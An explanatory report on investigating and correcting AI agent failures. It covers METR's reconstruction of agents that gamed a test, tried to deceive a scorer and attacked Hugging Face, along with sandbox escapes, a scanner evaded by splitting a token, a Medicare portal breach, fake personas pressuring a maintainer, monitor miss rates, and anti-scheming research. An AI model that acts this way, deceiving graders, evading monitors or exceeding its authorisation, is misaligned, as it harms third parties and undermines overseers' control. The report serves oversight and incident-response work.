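*T* is the *temperature*. Suppose the only candidates are "accept", with a score of 2, and "query", with a score of 1. The probability of "accept" is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The software then draws a token at random, and the *seed* fixes the sequence of random numbers it uses. Without the seed, each rerun uses new random numbers and may pick a different token. Even with the seed, tiny rounding differences on a busy server can change a close choice.

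Small chances of divergence add up over a long run. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating each step, given the same history, it has a 36% chance of exactly reproducing a 20-step run and a less than 1% chance of exactly reproducing a 100-step run.

The environment may also have changed by the time an engineer reruns the wholesaler's task. Someone may have corrected the order, or the supplier may have replied. The engineer can feed the stored tool results back to the agent, but this works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it looks up a different order, the record has no result for it, and the engineer has to query today's database or make up a result. A copy of the database from the day of the incident would be better. For the same reason, Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and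 after an agent uses it.

Since exact reproduction is unlikely, investigators compare failure rates across reruns. Suppose the agent accepts the higher price in 60 of 100 reruns with the suspicious line in the invoice and in 15 of 100 without it. At most 15 of those 60 acceptances would have happened anyway, so the line was necessary for at least 45, or three quarters. If the reruns match the original conditions, and ignoring chance variation in the two counts, there is at least a 75% chance that the agent would not have accepted the price in the original run without the line. Operators can seldom reach a more certain conclusion about a single run, and rare faults take far more reruns.

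All of this requires a model that someone is still willing to run. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators did not have one.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Greenblatt was under contract to METR.

The events they reconstructed began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of text, the "flag", as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a software repository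 they all used. On the evening of 8 July one of them left a message there asking for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent the next days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. On 10 July, one agent looking for clues about the scorer found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and about 700 agents joined the attack the next day.

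Early on 12 July a large share of the runs stopped at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

#### How complete was the evidence?

The team worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

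On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found transcripts for only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

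With the larger set of transcripts, the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, and six of the other seven to a probable author. METR concludes that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could be from about 86% to 97%. The team could run this test because the board and the transcripts were separate records.

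The missing transcripts had caused misunderstandings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in a joint project. It was an agent's name, and one of the agents that used it had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated them instead. Agents often came across the time by accident, for instance in the reply from a website, and the team used these moments as fixed points. For the *k*th of *n* messages between two fixed points t₁ and t₂, the estimate was

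t ≈ t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁)

If two messages have known times of 10:00 and 10:20 and there are 40 messages between them, the method gives the tenth a time of 10:05. To check the method, the team hid each of about 139,000 known times and estimated it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to cluster, so the check tests the method least where it is weakest, in stretches with few known times. Such errors matter for working out which agent had an idea first and which ones copied it.

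No team could read this much text in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode never made clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated how worrying it was.

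GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught any. Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though that model might have made similar mistakes.

#### What the records could explain

The evidence about what the agents did is strong despite these problems. The board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's technical timeline come from different systems, and they agree at points where the investigators could compare them. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding at that time that their credentials no longer worked.

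Hugging Face could trace how the intruders moved through its servers, and METR relied partly on the company's timeline for those technical details. But a victim's logs don't include the agent's reasoning text. The malicious code reached Hugging Face as a draft titled "CI diagnostics", which looks like routine maintenance. Someone with the agent's transcript could connect that draft to the attack and to the attempt to cheat on a test at another company.

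Some doubt about the records remains. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the tool records, apparently only as small tests, though the investigators could have missed subtler changes. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks significant changes to the board are unlikely but cannot rule them out. A hash chain with outside checkpoints could have shown whether any were made.

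To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The labels are also based on what the agents wrote, which may not be what led them to act.

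The agents' behaviour supports some of these stated reasons. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test and could benefit only the other agents, which is hard to explain if they didn't mean what they wrote about helping. Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

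The case has every kind of cause in Ezell and colleagues' framework. The shared repository let supposedly isolated agents see one another, which is a system factor. The impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and the mistaken belief about the scorer was an error of understanding. The records document each cause but don't show how much each contributed. It's plausible that the impossible tasks were essential. To test this, someone would have to run the same agents on only solvable tasks and see whether they still looked for one another.

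About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but querying the model would have been the most informative experiment. Developers will probably face the same choice after other serious incidents, and letting investigators use the model in a sealed test environment would be better than either blocking all access or leaving it available.

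The largest gap in the investigation concerns training. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from strangers as instructions. The investigators could not follow this up because their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded possible remedies and whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could say a lot about what happened and something about why, but had little basis for judging whether it would happen again.

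#### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June and that the final significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July.

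Those dates left out much of the activity. According to OpenAI's own presentation on the incident, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The Indian Express's criticism of these limits seems fair. The boards had been appearing for two months, but the terms kept the investigators from determining whether the July incident was isolated or the worst case of a recurring problem. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry.

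Within that scope, the access was unusually good. The investigators saw transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. After the first visit, they proposed collecting a broader set of transcripts but offered to go ahead without it if the report stated the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, which was faster, but collected most of the missing transcripts after seeing in the second draft how much was absent.

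OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, down from more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR had seen the original material and could have refused to sign the statement. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before both came out on 26 August, and it does not vouch for that report's claims.

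METR took no payment apart from the credits. The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside inquiries. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. METR says these considerations affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that it stands by its findings.

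## Can people notice a failure in time, stop the agent and undo its actions?

Outside investigators began reading the Hugging Face transcripts more than two weeks after the attack ended. To limit the damage from a fault, someone has to notice it while the agent is working or soon afterwards, stop the agent, and undo its actions. The wholesaler could have a clerk approve each email before the agent sends it, have software check the emails, or read a sample of finished runs.

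### How carefully people read approval prompts

An *approval prompt* shows a person the action an agent is about to take and holds it until the person accepts or refuses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed one by default before running a command or editing a file. In August 2026, an automated check called auto mode became the default on Claude Code's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

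Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

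Anthropic was testing its own product and had a reason to want this result. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system, but they also knew someone was evaluating them. An engineer would have to be several times more careful than these testers to be a dependable safeguard.

People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Some users may have rejected sound plans because they preferred another approach. But users may also examine plans more closely because plans appear less often than permission requests and come with more explanation. The wholesaler might get better decisions from its clerk if it asked only about emails that accept a higher price and showed the two prices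 side by side.

Many users let the agent act without asking for approval. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

Experienced users apparently let agents run without approvals more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more while they work. The Decoder reports from a February 2026 Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40% after 750 sessions, and adds that interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. The figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments, since they may do so only to change the task.

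### Reviewing finished work

A person can also check an agent's finished work before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of review at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The engineers submit each code change as a *pull request*, which a colleague traditionally reads before it enters the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

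By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Automated review covered 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

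The company's code did not get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. The automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human attention, or the human reviews may not have caught much before. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and incidents, and they studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

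They connect their findings to warnings in older automation research that people rely too much on systems they can't keep up with. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Anthropic's experiment fits this description, but fatigue from answering prompts would produce a similar decline over a session. In either case, an operator should work out how much time each review gets. If the wholesaler's clerk has two hours a day for 300 emails, each one gets 24 seconds.

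### Sampling and automated alerts

If nobody has time to read every run, a clerk can read a random sample. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and mishandles 20 of them. A clerk who reads 50 runs has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20, but only a 5% chance of reading any particular one. Sampling is a reasonable way to learn that a fault exists and roughly how often it occurs. It rarely stops a particular email, because the clerk usually reads the run after the agent has sent the email.

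Software can check every action before it happens. Anthropic's auto mode lets low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead and sends the rest to a classifier, which is another language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose, which might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about any action it flags.

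In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Miss rates were lower in later tests on different material, at 11% for the dangerous commands shown to the testers and 7% for synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic had used some of these synthetic attacks to improve the classifier.

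When real faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. At the rates in the first test, the classifier would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so five in six alarms would be false. False alarms do little harm in auto mode, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach. If every alarm went to a person, that person would soon expect most of them to be mistaken.

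In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. A classifier for the wholesaler could make the same mistake by treating "sort out this invoice" as permission to accept a higher price.

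After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### What stopping an agent involves

Ending the agent's process prevents further calls to the model, but the agent may already have started other programs, copied a key or left instructions elsewhere. The table shows what else may need to be stopped and who can stop it.

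| Step | What may continue without it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The agent keeps making tool calls | The operator, if it runs the harness; otherwise the company that hosts it |
| Revoke credentials | Anyone or anything with a copy of the key can still use it | Whoever issued the key, often at the operator's request |
| Halt sub-agents | Agents that the first one started carry on with their tasks | The operator, for those in its own harness |
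| Cancel scheduled jobs | A job set for midnight runs although the agent has stopped | The operator on its own machines; the outside service elsewhere |
| Remove accounts, messages and code left outside | Other people or agents find and use them | The outside service |
| Tell affected third parties | They don't know that they need to repair or check anything | The operator, though it can't make them act |

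The wholesaler controls most of this if it runs its own harness and issues the agent's keys. With a hosted product, the wholesaler has to rely on the vendor's controls and on withdrawing any access it gave the vendor. In both cases it can halt only the sub-agents it knows about, so it needs the log of which agent delegated what.

It is safer to end an agent's process first and revoke its keys immediately afterwards, because an agent whose key suddenly stops working might search for others. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent that met a login error began searching files and settings for other keys.

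What an agent leaves on other companies' systems is harder to clean up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in which an agent posted public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub and left accounts there. Later agents working on the same task found and used them. Ending the first agent's run would not have prevented this.

### Undoing what the agent did

An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave its records inconsistent. The wholesaler's agent might have accepted €1,240 by email but not yet changed the order, which still lists €1,140. Operators can use four techniques to limit or repair such damage, all of which need some preparation.

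A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system at one moment. If the wholesaler saves its order database at noon and the agent corrupts it at 12:10, an engineer can restore the noon copy. Staff then lose whatever they entered in those ten minutes.

A *transaction* groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. The harness could have the agent change the price and mark the invoice for payment in one transaction. It could then check the result and cancel both changes if the price is wrong. The harness can cancel the changes only until it makes the transaction final, and cancelling them doesn't undo anything outside the database, such as an email the agent has already sent.

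A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one. If the agent pays an invoice twice, the wholesaler can ask for a refund. Both payments stay in the accounts, and the supplier has to cooperate.

*Delayed execution* holds an action for a set time before carrying it out. A cancelled email then leaves nothing to repair, provided that

time to notice + time to cancel < delay

If the system holds an email for 30 minutes before sending it, an alert after 5 minutes leaves the clerk 25 minutes to cancel it. The delay doesn't help if the clerk only reads a sample of runs the next morning, because the email has already been sent by then.

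| Type of action | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent overwrites a draft, and the system has kept the earlier version | Nothing, once someone restores it |
| Compensable | The agent pays an invoice twice | The wholesaler is without the money until the supplier refunds it |
| Irreversible | The agent emails a customer's bank details to a stranger | The stranger may keep or pass on a copy |

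Whether an action can be undone depends partly on earlier preparations. Deleting records from a live database is reversible if there is a recent snapshot and may be irreversible without one. Anthropic rates such a deletion 7 on its scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Published information is especially hard to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to share results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later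 record-breaking entries cited it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 produced during another company's evaluation.

The wholesaler could therefore save its clerk's attention for irreversible actions, delay payments and ordinary emails, and let the agent edit drafts without supervision.

### Two breaches and their dates

In the summer of 2026, AISI and OpenAI each ran agents that went beyond their tasks on the internet, and one organisation noticed much sooner than the other.

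| | AISI's cybersecurity test | OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | 25–28 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Operator noticed | 28 July | August, with a written record by the 12th |
| From first activity to noticing | About three days | Up to eight weeks |
| Affected party told | Before AISI published its account | 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach |

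AISI was testing seven models on a security challenge in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. On 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

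AISI took an hour to respond to the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. A later review found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system to monitor the test itself. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Human review stopped the worst attempt, in which the agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the maintainer was examining a proposed change to their own project. AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on people's vigilance. It found no resulting harm and plans to have METR review the incident independently.

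During an internal test, an OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

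The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would examine why. OpenAI found the breach in a search of billions of past runs that it started after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email.

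OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before sending that email. Its reason, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, was that it was "validating and investigating the facts". But during that time Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't know about the weakness and so couldn't fix it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. A short warning in August would have let the agency start repairs while OpenAI finished its investigation.

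The message also went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Kwon apologised at the hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. OpenAI told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. This is a large improvement, but one case isn't enough to tell how many breaches the new alarm misses.

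### Pausing a whole deployment

Stopping one run isn't enough when the same fault could appear in many. OpenAI faced this problem with the model that entered the training contest. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had released it to a limited group of its staff.

In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers from the server that scored them. A scanner detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A check on single actions can miss this because each step may look acceptable on its own.

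OpenAI paused all internal use of the model because of such incidents. Before restoring access, it trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, so the low rating depends heavily on what else was running on the machine. The replays also did not reproduce the original situations exactly, and the model did not always repeat the same misbehaviour.

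By 20 July 2026, several weeks after limited access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the internal deployment. This finding does not cover tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack a week earlier.

The company restarted in stages after a broader halt in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it restored a more restricted way of running code, assessed each workload before letting it resume, and reduced always-active permissions. After its own incident, the wholesaler could similarly start by letting the agent look up orders and draft emails, and restore its permission to send them only after a clerk has checked enough drafts.

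## Can the faulty behaviour be corrected, and how is the correction tested?

Stopping an agent and undoing its actions where possible does not remove the fault, which may return when the agent restarts. The wholesaler can narrow the agent's permissions, change its prompt or harness, or go back to an earlier version. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further, steer its activations or edit the weights directly. The table lists these corrections from the outermost part of the agent to the innermost, with rough estimates of how long each takes once someone has found the fault.

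| Correction | Who can make it | Time | What else it may change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Operator | Minutes to hours | Blocks some legitimate actions | The agent reaches the same result by a route the rule doesn't cover |
| New prompt or harness code | Operator, or the vendor of a hosted agent | Minutes to days | Quality of unrelated work | The model ignores the instruction, or the new code has a bug |
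| Return to an earlier version | Whoever controls that version | Hours to a day | Removes later improvements | The earlier version has the fault too, or no longer exists |
| Further training | Developer, or an operator with open weights | Under an hour for a small model, weeks for a large one | Other behaviour and abilities | The model behaves well only in situations that resemble the tests |
| Steering | Whoever runs the model and holds its weights | Hours, given labelled examples | Turns some correct actions into faulty ones | The direction stops working when the prompt changes |
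| Editing the weights | Whoever holds the weights | Minutes per fact | Answers to related questions | The old answer returns when the question changes |

### Permissions, prompts and harness code

A permission can prevent a fault without changing the model's tendency to produce it. Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent a separate tool for accepting prices, which takes an order number and an amount and refuses any amount above the one in the order. The tool enforces this limit whatever the model writes, and an engineer can test it like any other code. But the agent could still write "we accept €1,240" in an ordinary email. To prevent that, the wholesaler would have to restrict ordinary emails too, perhaps to a few templates, which would make the agent less useful. If one invoice in twenty contains a legitimate price increase, staff would also have to handle 50 of every 1,000 invoices themselves.

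A change to the prompt or harness takes fewer resources but can affect work unrelated to the fault. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three product changes, none of which involved the model's weights.

| Change | Shipped | Reverted or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
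| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | The agent was forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

The second change was supposed to clear the agent's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it, and engineers took more than a week to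 confirm the cause.

The third change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed (*ablation*). One test showed a 3% drop in performance. Such a drop is hard to detect. If an agent's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, an engineer would need about 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

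Some users found the problem in their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but an operator who keeps such records can make the same comparison without access to the model's weights.

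Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. The wholesaler could release a new prompt gradually by using it for one invoice in twenty for a week and keeping the old prompt for the rest.

### Returning to an earlier version

An operator can restore an earlier version of a model before anyone has found the cause of a fault. OpenAI did this after releasing an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous model the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

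The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI released the update. The company later said it should have paid more attention to those testers.

The wholesaler can restore its own prompt and harness in the same way if it has kept every version. If the model is closed, the wholesaler can return to an earlier one only while the developer still offers it. Restoring the software doesn't change the agent's memory. If the faulty version had saved a note that this supplier's price increases are always acceptable, the earlier version would read that note and might act on it.

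A developer that finds a fault before release does not need a rollback. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it also went beyond what the user had authorised more often, sometimes by using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

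OpenAI reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, kept within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. So a developer cannot assume that a correction will carry over to the next model, even within the same family.

GPT-6.1 Astra also gave up on difficult tasks less readily than its predecessor. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. The wholesaler would face a similar trade-off if it taught its agent to query prices. An agent that queried every invoice would never accept a wrong price, but it would be useless. A test of the correction therefore has to include invoices that the agent should approve without a query.

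Withholding a model from release does not prevent harm from its use inside the company. Mint notes that many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI plans to keep the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

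### Further training

Training changes the model's tendency to misbehave, so it can help in situations that no permission or instruction anticipated. One common method, *direct preference optimisation*, uses pairs of responses to the same input. For the wholesaler's invoice, the preferred response *q* would query the price and the rejected response *a* would accept it. If π₀ is the model's probability for a response before training and π its probability afterwards, training increases the margin

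m = ln(π(q) / π₀(q)) − ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

If training doubles the probability of *q* and halves that of *a*, the margin m is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the weights to raise this margin across many pairs, but the same weights also produce everything else the model writes. Training on a few hundred invoices could therefore teach the model to argue with suppliers in general instead of just to check prices.

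Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to correct a more serious fault in two OpenAI models, their tendency to take covert actions such as breaking a rule and hiding it. They trained the models to reason about a written set of principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

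That is a large reduction, but part of it may come from the models recognising tests. After the training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. The rate in real use could therefore be higher than 0.4%. Both models are now old, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also behaved worse in the blackmail experiment when researchers suppressed its recognition of the test.

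#### Automating the search for a correction

Developers have begun to use agents to find training methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this approach on ten faults in small open-weight models. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and send the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

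The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers measured each fault with three to five benchmarks and combined the results using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%.

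| Fault | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Stating something the model has reason to think false | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Letting a person's demographic group affect the answer | 60% |
| Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Taking harmful actions to gain power | 41% |
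| Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For the wholesaler, the results suggest that training might help more against hidden instructions in invoices than against a tendency to agree with whoever writes to the agent. But each figure is the best of many attempts, usually about 150 or more, and is probably partly due to luck.

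The evidence that the corrections generalise is stronger. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The trained models also did better than the originals in almost every condition when the researchers tested them with Petri, an auditing tool in which another model plays out scenarios that might provoke misbehaviour. The methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, too. However, when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

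The checks for side effects were narrower, covering general knowledge, school-level maths and the ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay below the original score, so a method that caused a small decline could pass. They acknowledge that their methods may damage abilities they did not measure. They also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer may well carry out later.

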